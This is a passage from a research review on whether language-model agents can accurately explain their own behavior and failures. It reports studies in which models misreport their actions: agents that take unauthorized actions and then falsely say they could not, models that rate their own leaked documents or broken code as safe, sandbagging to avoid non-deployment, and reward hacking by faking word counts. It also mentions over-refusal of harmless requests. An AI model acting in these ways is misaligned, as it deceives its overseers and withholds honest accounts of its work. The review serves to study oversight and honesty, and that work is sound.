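Psychological questionnaires can also be used to compare what models say about themselves with what they do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about specific tasks, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game, and then gave them the tasks. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is within the range psychologists find between people's intentions and behavior. Answers to questions about broad personality traits barely predicted behavior.

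When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a new conversation, separate from the questionnaire, the correlation between the models' answers and their behavior fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy stayed fairly stable, but their behavior changed. Having the questionnaire in the conversation had apparently influenced how sycophantic they were, so the initial agreement wasn't evidence of self-knowledge. Overall, only two of the 11 models still gave answers that predicted their behavior.

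The fourth task measured stereotyped associations. The models' behavior was very consistent across conversations, which suggests a disposition fixed by training. Yet the correlation between what the models said they would do and what they did was −0.59 in the same conversation and −0.66 in separate ones, so stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses. An outside observer who knew this pattern could predict the models' behavior better than one who believed their stated intentions.

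These failures might have occurred because the questionnaires were designed for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 questions about how language models behave, covering habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times and gave a stable description of itself. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' behavior. Their ratings correlated with the self-descriptions at only 0.09 on average, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. A panel of three language models also rated the behavior, and its ratings agreed with the people's much better than the self-descriptions did, at 0.51.

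Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Models' self-descriptions matched people's ratings somewhat better on wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40, but even that correlation's interval included zero.

Contreras also found a reason to be cautious about using language models as outside observers. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to the user and engages with a request), the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings from the panel of language models and at 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant. If it replicates, one explanation may be that a model agrees with another model's self-description because both reflect the same idea of a good assistant.

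A model can also misjudge the advice it gives. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared 25 models' descriptions of how they advise people with the advice they gave in realistic dilemmas. The study used dilemmas that divided people, so that a model couldn't do well by following an obvious social norm. All the models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. A seven-point rating and a percentage aren't directly comparable, so the more telling result is that the self-ratings often didn't show which models were more impulsive.

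### Why the results differ

Models have the clearest advantage over outside observers on questions about a single short reply or a single computation. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because information about the reply is present in the computation when the model processes a prompt, and training can teach the model to report it. Under this explanation, a rate across many situations isn't present in any single computation because it results from applying the same weights repeatedly, so training can at most teach the model the rate as a fact.

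This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The models in Betley's and Plunkett's experiments could report general tendencies, though these were simple preferences that the researchers had recently instilled through narrow training. The tendencies Blandfort and Pawar studied came from ordinary training and varied with the situation, as an agent's habits of testing its work probably do.

Training for self-prediction also matters. Binder's and Li's teams found large advantages only after such training, and untrained Qwen could barely predict the effect of a hint. Most of the weak results come from models without this training, which agents asked to write lessons normally lack too. But training can't be the only difference, because the models Binder's team trained still had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy.

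The size of the advantage also depends on the observer. A model can beat chance without any self-knowledge, and it needs little to beat an observer with less information. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) counts a model as having privileged access only if it explains itself better than another model with equal resources and equal access to the first model's inputs and outputs. That observer could run the first model and watch what it does, so self-simulation alone would give the first model no advantage.

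Even questions about a model's internal state may be easy for an outsider to answer. Singh and colleagues reexamined an experiment in which a model was given sentences with labels computed from its own internal states, then had to predict the labels of new sentences. The original researchers took the model's good performance as evidence of introspection. But a simple classifier given only numerical representations of the input words did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

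### Who should write an agent's lessons

If a model has only a general theory of how AI systems behave, builders should choose whoever analyzes logs best, whether that is a stronger model or a person. Records from many runs, some with close deadlines and some without, would help. When builders ask the agent's own model, they could ask what a capable AI agent would probably do in the same situation, since this wording produced answers that were less flattering but no less accurate.

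If models do have privileged access to the causes of single decisions, builders should ask the model that acted, and ask something specific, such as whether it would have run the tests if it had a week to spare. It may also help to ask at the end of the original conversation, where the model processes the same text with the same weights, so the internal states behind its decision are still available. A summary pasted into a new conversation doesn't recreate those states. On the evidence so far, the model would probably also need training to report what those states contain.

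If the advantage comes from resemblance between models, a model closely related to the agent's could write the lessons. Upgrading the agent to a very different model would then remove any advantage it had in explaining its older runs.

None of these experiments compared an agent's lessons with an outsider's. To compare them directly, researchers would give both the same logs, ask each what caused the same actions, and run counterfactual tests on their answers. The evidence so far favors an outsider with many records for claims about an agent's habits. The agent's own account is most useful for explaining a particular decision, where the trained models did best.

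## Whether training can make self-explanations accurate

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) points out that ordinary training rewards a model for true statements about the world but not about itself. To reward accurate self-descriptions too, developers need to know what caused the model's behavior, which they can't learn from a log. They can find out by running many counterfactual tests, then use the results as training data.

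### Training data with known causes

To train a model to explain its behavior accurately, researchers change one feature of a prompt, run the model on both versions and record whether its behavior changes. If an agent skips its tests about as often with a distant deadline as with a close one, the correct answer to "Would a distant deadline have made a difference?" is no, and training rewards that answer. An answer that attributes the skipped tests to the close deadline gets no reward, however sensible it sounds.

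In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) applied this to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They planted cues, such as a professor's opinion, in questions with two possible answers, and had the model answer with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicted the first model's answer to the version without it. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. Training then made the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely.

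They scored the result with a measure that penalizes both missed influences and false alarms:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A simulator that catches a quarter of the influenced answers and never raises a false alarm scores 50%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

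In one example, a woman has eaten the donut her husband was saving, and the user suggests that this wasn't morally unacceptable. Before training, the model agreed because the offense was minor. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. The model was still sycophantic, but a reader could now tell from its explanation. The training aimed to make this visible, since the reward doesn't depend on which evidence the model relies on.

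The gains were much smaller outside this setting. When the changes were more varied, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from its reasoning. Training also helped less with cues against an option. It raised the G-mean of Qwen3-235B from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts trained separate models on planted cues and on varied changes and saw no transfer between the two, so a model can evidently learn to admit one kind of influence without learning to explain itself in general.

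### Finding causes that nobody planted

Planted cues are convenient because the experimenter already knows what to remove, but the cause of an agent's mistake isn't known in advance. *Would this change your answer?* describes CHIVE, a pipeline that searches for the cause.

CHIVE runs a target model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out surprising behavior. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behavior still occurs. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

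In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, but it remained common when they were renamed "upper" and "lower". Gemma had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic.

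The researchers graded against an investigation's experiments rather than its written explanation, which may still be incomplete or partly wrong. They turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if by at most 15. They left out the cases in between. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigator had thought each of them promising enough to test.

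The researchers then trained two models to judge such claims about their own behavior with a yes or no. Claude Opus ran the investigations of Qwen3-8B. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so its improvement couldn't come from a stronger model's insight. Both models got better at judging claims from new investigations, including some that used prompts from a different source. They became about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and just read the transcripts.

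They also improved on planted hints, which the training hadn't targeted. The researchers showed each model a response that agreed with a hint and asked whether removing the hint would have changed the answer. In half the cases it would have. The table gives the share of "yes" answers:

| Who judged | User's opinion, hint mattered | User's opinion, hint didn't matter | Exam hint mattered | Exam hint didn't matter |
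|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 judging Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 judging Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always said the hint had changed its answer, and the large model almost never said so. Training corrected much of the small model's over-reporting. The large model learned to rank cases well by how likely the hint was to have changed its answer, but it still said yes too rarely. When a user's opinion had changed its answer, it denied this 89% of the time.

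A model writing a lesson also has to come up with the cause, which is harder than judging a cause someone else proposes. The researchers tested whether models could learn to do this by training them on full reports of the investigations, including the causes, the supporting experiments and the failed hypotheses. The training clearly helped in only one case. When asked why it gave an answer, Qwen3.5-397B got better at attributing the answer to the hint only when the hint had mattered, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%. Guessing would give 50%, and Opus 4.8 reached 64%. Qwen3-8B didn't improve.

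On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific experiments and were often wrong. The format probably encourages this, since the reports used for training cite measured rates and a model that imitates them reports results for experiments nobody has run. A lesson in this style would look better supported than an ordinary one but would be no more reliable.

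### Explanations that keep up with the model

Training a model on records of its own behavior also changes that behavior. The labels describe an earlier checkpoint, so one would expect the trained model to explain that checkpoint's behavior accurately rather than its own.

*Introspective Coupling* reports the opposite. The researchers recorded how Qwen3-8B's behavior changed when they removed a cue, then trained it to predict those changes. The training minimized

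error on the explanations + λ · (distance from the original model's behavior)

where λ sets how strongly the second term holds the model's behavior in place. Some drift remained. On held-out exam questions with hints, the trained model's explanations matched its current behavior 88% of the time and the original model's behavior 78.5% of the time, even though every training label came from the original.

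The most informative cases are those where old and new behavior differed. In these cases, the explanations matched the current model's behavior rather than the old model's 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. With λ at zero, behavior drifted much further, and the explanations fit the old model better than the new one.

The researchers suspected that the labels must match the model's current behavior often enough throughout training. To test this, they generated new labels at every step and made a chosen share of them wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right. At 60% or below, both versions of the model gave poor explanations.

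This condition is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained Qwen on labels taken from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, but it still described itself better than it described Llama. Perhaps Llama's labels did less damage than random errors because they follow a consistent pattern. The researchers also found evidence against the condition when they varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

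For developers, the most useful result is that a model trained to explain some of its behavior can also explain other behavior it learns at the same time. The researchers taught the model to answer nonsense questions but gave it no explanations for them. It then predicted the effect of removing a hint from those questions with 90.5% accuracy. An agent whose behavior changes during an update might therefore describe the new behavior without new labels, if the update includes explanation training. So far, the evidence comes from narrow tasks, with a separate model trained for each.

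### Training models to confess

Counterfactual labels require many reruns. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that needs none. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to report which instructions it should have followed, whether it followed them, and any doubts or judgment calls. A judge model scores this confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way.

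If a single reward covered both the work and the report, a model that cheated successfully could lose reward by admitting it. Separating the rewards removes that cost. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue further that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the second reward. Suppose a coding task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favor the trick. If the model then denies cheating, the denial might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can admit the trick and point to the line of code that performs it, which is easy for the judge to check. Honesty pays whenever

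P(judge accepts the admission) > P(judge accepts the denial)

so the judge doesn't have to be impossible to fool.

OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the model learned to print the required number after each sentence whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate during training. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model eventually confessed to nearly all of its failures.

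When training doesn't reward candor, how often a model admits failure can vary widely from one run to the next. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training 20 times on a small Qwen model that already tended to admit failure, rewarding it only for solving arithmetic puzzles. Across the runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures. Even tiny differences in how the hardware rounded numbers could change the direction in which the admission rate moved. The model's use of a polite phrase was just as erratic when training gave no rule for it, but almost perfectly consistent when a marker in the prompt called for it. Feng and colleagues didn't test a separate reward for honesty, but their results suggest that developers who want reliable admissions have to train for them.

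OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. As OpenAI defines it, this figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then failed to confess, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its violations. If the model had misbehaved in a tenth of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess to almost half of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't notice its mistake.

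Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. After training, when the model had misbehaved, it was more likely to say so and to accept that it had failed an objective. But it seemed less likely to confess in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The test's instructions said developers wouldn't deploy the model if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit.

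A lesson with the same flaw would report the event correctly and leave out the motive. The argument for confessions is also weaker for motives. A judge can check whether a line of code cheats, but it can't tell from a transcript whether a deadline caused the cheating. "Because the deadline was close" is therefore an easy answer, and the judge has no grounds to reject it. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor trying to detect the influence of a hint or bias did worse in many cases with the confession than with the chain of thought. Confession training is better suited to a lesson's claim about what happened than to its claim about why it happened.

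Models can also confess to things that aren't true of them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tracked confessions to 14 implanted quirks and found that rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. One control model, which had learned from a harmless teacher, gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession that matched none of the quirks. Its details mostly followed from the question. An agent that expects every lesson to contain a fault could likewise report one that isn't real.

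### A theory of the model or access to its workings

A model can learn to predict its own behavior as an outsider would, by finding patterns in examples, such as a tendency to give in to professors. The objection to all this training is that it may teach the model only these patterns, without giving it any access to what happened inside it on a particular occasion.

CHIVE's data support the objection. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then on an equal number about Llama. In each case, the other model predicted the target's behavior as well as the target did. Li and colleagues had found a large self-advantage for Qwen over Llama on questions about removing a hint, so the subject matter may explain the difference. With hints, a model can learn the regularities quickly and then improve by using whatever private information it has. CHIVE's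 claims are so varied that both models may still have been learning the regularities when training ended. The advantage may also just be fragile.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's internal state, and none helped it predict the effect of an edit. The tools often detected both the feature in the prompt and the resulting behavior, but they almost never indicated that one caused the other. One tool's output contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. The internal state may contain this information in a form these tools miss, but a model that could read its own internal state might not find the cause there.

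*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports the strongest evidence that training can make self-explanations accurate. The researchers added a role to Qwen3.6-27B called the observer, which shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about the assistant in the third person. They rewarded answers that matched what the assistant did. On five tests covering sycophancy, lying, cheating on code and similar conduct, the observer's average AUC was 0.907 (guessing would score 0.5). Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data, reached only 0.684 and 0.647.

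That gap probably overstates the value of shared weights, because the trained outsiders are a weak benchmark. A more capable outside model that had no such training and only read the transcripts scored 0.828, well above both of them. When the observer and an outside monitor reasoned before answering, they scored about the same (0.823 and 0.822). The researchers say the observer may just be modeling the assistant's behavior.

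*Introspective Coupling* offers more direct evidence. The researchers copied parts of the model's internal state from one prompt to another and measured the effect on both its answer and its explanation. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained with λ at zero. The explanations therefore seem to draw on some of the computation that produces the answers. This is a sort of access, but a model that simulates its own answer would show the same pattern, so the access needn't include any record of why the model acted as it did.

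### When the difference matters for lessons

Someone who wants to know whether a deadline made an agent skip its tests can use a correct prediction from any source. If the prediction rests on a theory, a stronger outside model can make it just as well, as Opus 4.8 did without any training. If the run is easy to repeat, a few dollars of reruns will answer the question better than either model's prediction. Trained self-explanations are most useful when repeating the run is impractical, such as when the website has changed or the customer has left.

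The difference matters when two runs have the same log but different causes, because a theory based on visible behavior leads to the same explanation for both. It also matters after an update, because a theory learned from old records goes out of date, whereas an explanation that shares computation with the behavior can change along with it.

When a model is trained to report on its own misbehavior, the same weights produce both the reports and the misbehavior, so training that corrupts one could corrupt the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains honest reporting into a separate set of added weights, which are switched off while the model does its normal work. This keeps the training for reporting from affecting the normal work, but a change to the underlying model could still affect the reporting. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the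 observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

All of the counterfactual labels come from edits to the context, so they identify triggers. They can still reveal a disposition when repeated edits make no difference. In one CHIVE investigation, a model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, so the investigator concluded that the model had a strong default of plotting sine waves in MATLAB. The same kind of evidence could support a lesson that names an agent's habit.

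## Whether false lessons come from poor feedback or from the model's own leanings

An agent may write a false lesson because it lacks the information to diagnose its failure and makes up a plausible explanation. Or it may have the information, but its weights make it more likely to give a certain kind of explanation. In the earlier formula for a lesson, P(ℓ | log, J; θ), poor feedback is a fault in the log and a leaning is a fault in θ.

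Poor feedback and the model's own leanings can act together, since whatever the model uses to fill a gap in the feedback has to come from its weights. If poor feedback is the cause, adding the missing facts should make the lessons true. If the cause is a leaning, the model should still give the false story after the facts are added, and the story may change when a different model, or the same model in a different role, reads the same log.

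### The agent that kept looking for a tomato

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, argue that poor feedback is the cause. They went through published Reflexion logs in which gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, attempted 134 ALFWorld household tasks up to 15 times each. The verdict on each attempt was a bare pass or fail. To find the tasks where the agent had stopped learning, they computed a repetition rate:

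repetition rate = (later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first)

Of the 50 tasks that needed any reflection, 16 had a rate of at least 0.5. The agent wrote 121 reflections on those 16 tasks, and none named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

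Dixit and colleagues reason that an agent told only that it failed can't identify which step went wrong, so it invents a diagnosis. They wrote a parser that searches the log for repeated actions and actions that got the response "Nothing happens," and they added these failures to the instructions for writing the reflection. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, compared with 2 when the researchers wiped its memory before each attempt.

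However, missing information can't explain the tomato. The environment restated the task at the start of every attempt, so the mug was always in the agent's context. Besides listing failures, the new instructions also began with the task description and told the model to name the exact objects in its log, which could have raised the share of correct mentions even without the parser.

Results from a newer model also count against poor feedback as the cause of this error. When gpt-4o-mini attempted the same 16 tasks with the usual Reflexion method, all 142 of its reflections named the right object. The feedback was just as poor; only the model had changed. But gpt-4o-mini still solved only 2 of the tasks. It also made a new kind of mistake, writing reflections as numbered lists of advice and then entering the advice as commands, which were invalid in the environment. As Dixit and colleagues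 acknowledge, a reflection can name the right object and still misdiagnose the failure.

The tomato probably persisted because the agent's stored reflections gave it a tomato to copy each time it wrote a new one. This kind of copying can do harm. On two of the 16 tasks, the agent took 7 and 8 attempts with its memory and one attempt without it. The other 14 are harder to interpret. The agent failed them even without memory, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to a lack of ability. They count none of the 16 as solved by the original agent, but they also list how many attempts it took to solve each one, with ten or fewer for 12 of the tasks.

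Poor feedback better explains the results from WebShop, a simulated online store. In 56% of the reflections from stuck runs, the agent described the failure, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which requirement (size, color or price) the item didn't meet. A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't contain that information. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems where the feedback includes the failed test, the agent got stuck on 4 of 23 problems, compared with 55 of 67 tasks in WebShop. Shopping and programming differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Even with test results, the agent wrote nearly the same diagnosis nine times for one HumanEval problem and never identified the input that sent its program into an endless loop.

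### Finding the step that went wrong

Newer models may do better when they can read a full log. Benchmarks for *failure attribution* test this by giving a model the log of a failed run and asking which step was decisive. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one where a corrected action would have turned the failure into a success.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains annotated logs from multi-agent systems. *Who&When Pro* (2026) uses a more controlled method. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects one failure and lets the run continue, so the cause of each failure is known. This method produced 12,326 failed runs.

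*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on these benchmarks. The DeFA method maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces the failure back through the map.

| Logs | Who looked for the decisive step | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
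| Who&When | Best original method (Zhang and colleagues) | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs (9 steps on average) | Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Zheng and colleagues) | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long logs (29 steps on average) | The same five models (Zheng and colleagues) | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all logs | Three other models reading the whole log at once (Deng and colleagues) | 15–18% |
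| Who&When, all logs | DeFA with its best model (Deng and colleagues) | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | The same three models reading the whole log at once (Deng and colleagues) | 68–72% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA with its best model (Deng and colleagues) | 80.3% |

With the same prompting, the same three models scored about 16% on the older benchmark and about 70% on the newer one. Injected errors may stand out more than the errors agents make on their own, and some of the older annotations may be wrong. A run can also have several defensible answers, which is why *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for more than one. Even on Who&When Pro, the three models identified the type of error only 26% to 28% of the time, and DeFA's best result was 41%. A lesson has to explain what went wrong as well as where, and the models are much worse at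 identifying what went wrong.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked such answers against measurements. They took failed runs by a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and restarted the agent from many points in each run. This let them estimate

V(t) = P(the agent succeeds | the first t steps of the run)

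The drop at step t is V(t−1) − V(t). If the agent succeeds in 60% of restarts from just before a step and in 10% from just after it, that step lowered its chance of success by 50 percentage points.

For 47 failed runs, the researchers asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, to mark the first mistake. Of 188 answers, 7 named the step where the agent's chance of success fell the most. At 66% of the steps the models marked, that chance didn't fall at all. The researchers also mixed in ten successful runs, and both GPT-6 models marked a mistake in eight of them, although they could have answered that there was none. A successful run can still contain a mistake. But if a model tends to find a fault whenever asked for one, an agent that must write a lesson after every run will probably invent some.

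Some of the 66% of marked steps with no drop in V may still be real mistakes, because V depends on what this agent usually does. Suppose the agent always misreads a certain kind of file. Its chance of success is then close to zero before it opens the file, so V doesn't drop when it misreads it. A model that marks the misreading has still found a real mistake. Other failures build up gradually, without a single decisive step. The measurements therefore count mainly against lessons that claim a run was going well until one particular step.

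A model might also have the information and not use it. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the failing step from the internal states of small open-weight models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier was right on 47.6% of short logs, while the model itself answered correctly on 14.3% with the best prompt. They conclude that the models' internal states contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. But the classifier learned from annotated examples, so it may have picked up what failing steps in this benchmark usually look like, which the model had no chance to learn. The researchers also raised the model's accuracy to 30.2% by steering its answers with the parts of it that tended to attend to the failing step. They chose those parts using annotated examples too, so this result isn't conclusive either.

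### The same failure from two roles

Researchers can test for a leaning by keeping the information fixed and changing something that shouldn't matter. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* changes the model's role. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 accounts of failures that each had two defensible causes, one internal to the agent, such as a logic error, and one external, such as a vague request. Six models then had to choose between the two causes twice for each account, once as the agent reflecting on its own work and once as an outside auditor.

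The models blamed circumstances when cast as the actor and the agent when cast as the observer in 5% to 31% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of failure. They did the reverse in 1% to 10%. This defensive pattern was more common than its reverse for every model. If the changes of verdict were just noise, both directions would be about equally common.

GPT-5.1 was the least defensive when the failure involved a human user, but it blamed the agent from both roles in 94% of these cases. Since the accounts were supposed to leave the cause open, this suggests a leaning toward self-blame, though GPT-5.1 may instead have written accounts in which the agent did seem more at fault. A lesson from this model might sound accountable even when the real problem was the request.

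The researchers also built tests where they knew the cause of each failure, because accounts with no correct answer can't show which role leads a model to the wrong explanation. An agent had to answer questions about financial data or write database queries. In some cases it lacked the evidence it needed, an external cause, and in others it had the evidence but reasoned badly. When three open-weight models diagnosed these cases from a single point of view, they were right 44% to 53% of the time on the financial questions and 34% to 48% on the queries.

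The researchers then trained a small model to state the explanation its role suggested, argue against it using the evidence, and reach a verdict. It was 71.2% accurate on the financial questions and 61.4% on the queries. The defensive pattern appeared in 5.4% of cases on the financial questions and 10.2% on the queries. Those rates were 16.8% and 27.2% when the training left out the reward for a correct verdict, so rewarding the format of the argument was not enough to keep them as low.

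In these experiments, a sentence in the prompt assigned the model its role, and the model hadn't carried out the actions it judged. The results show that casting a model as the actor can change its diagnosis, but not how strong the effect is when the model really was the actor.

### Leniency toward its own actions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate their own actions for correctness or risk. The models rated an action either in the conversation where they had produced it or in a new conversation where the user presented it. They often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn.

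On software problems, the model's ratings in a new conversation separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated code from its previous turn and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. The model was most lenient toward broken code, which a lesson about a failure would have to explain. In a simulation involving confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself.

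Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if the code appeared in a new conversation. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when the researchers placed another author's work in the model's earlier turn. So the bias depends on both the structure of the conversation and the model's own output. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce it.

This complicates the earlier suggestion that builders ask for a lesson at the end of the original conversation, since the model may be more lenient there. Builders could ask why the model made a particular decision in the original conversation, then start a new conversation to ask whether the action was a mistake. But Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks and didn't test how the bias develops over a long run.

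### False reports with the log in view

Sometimes an agent gives a false account even when it has the facts. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave agents tasks in which one fact, such as a line in a policy, made an action unauthorized. Some agents read the fact and took the action anyway. In one pattern, the agent then asked for permission as if it hadn't acted yet, was refused, and reported that it couldn't complete the action.

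The agent's context already contained the information needed for a true report. To make that information harder to miss, the researchers inserted an accurate log of the agent's activity just before it wrote its report. This lowered the rate of false reports after such requests only from 0.80 to 0.71.

The rate of false reports also differed greatly between models. When agents took an unauthorized action and had enough information to recognize that it was unauthorized, 5% of Gemma-4's reports were false, compared with 71% of Muse's. The comparison is imperfect because the models didn't break the rules in exactly the same situations, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to feedback.

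Still, the refusal was in the agent's context too, and it provided a ready-made story. Fayyazi and colleagues call the misreports knowing because the facts were available, but a model can have a fact in its context without using it, as the agent with the tomato did. The result shows that supplying the facts doesn't always ensure an accurate report, but it doesn't show whether the agent intended to deceive. The agent was also reporting to a user about a forbidden action. An agent writing a lesson about a failed web search has much less reason to misreport.

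### An apparent bias that came from distance

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) describes a case where an apparent leaning had a different cause. Six agents handled successive stages of a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop. Arslan introduced a defect at one of the first five stages, and agents that noticed a problem reported where they thought it had started.

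The agents seemed very reluctant to blame their own company. When each stage belonged to a different company, agents based on GPT-4.1 mini correctly identified the origin of the problem in 6.1% of cases where it was their own company and 37.2% of cases where it was another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 18.5% and 63.8%.

But an agent whose own company was at fault was also the agent closest to the defect. The defect appeared in the material it received, so it attributed the defect to an earlier stage. Arslan tested this by giving all six stages to one company, which left no other company to blame. Accuracy one stage from the fault still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on the fault's position in the chain. At matching positions, accuracy was nearly the same whether one company owned the whole chain or three companies shared it (for example, 97.7% and 97.6%). The agents' apparent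 protection of their own company disappeared when distance and position were held fixed.

GPT-4.1 mini had a leaning, but it wasn't self-serving. When the defect was a missing record, the model blamed the first stage in 95% of its reports, even when the missing document, such as a final release check, clearly belonged to another part of the process.

An agent that blames a slow website for its failure may be reporting the last thing it saw before failing. To show that the agent is protecting itself, researchers would need to find that it blames the website less when explaining another agent's failure at the same point with the same log.

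### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the log lacks the relevant facts, builders should improve the feedback. A store could report which requirement an item failed to meet, and a household simulator could report why an action had no effect. Better analysis of the existing log can also help. When Deng and colleagues added DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns logs into reusable skills, the system's accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. But some failures have causes that aren't in any log, such as the chance failures in Nakayashiki's experiment, and in those cases the agent should be allowed to write no lesson.

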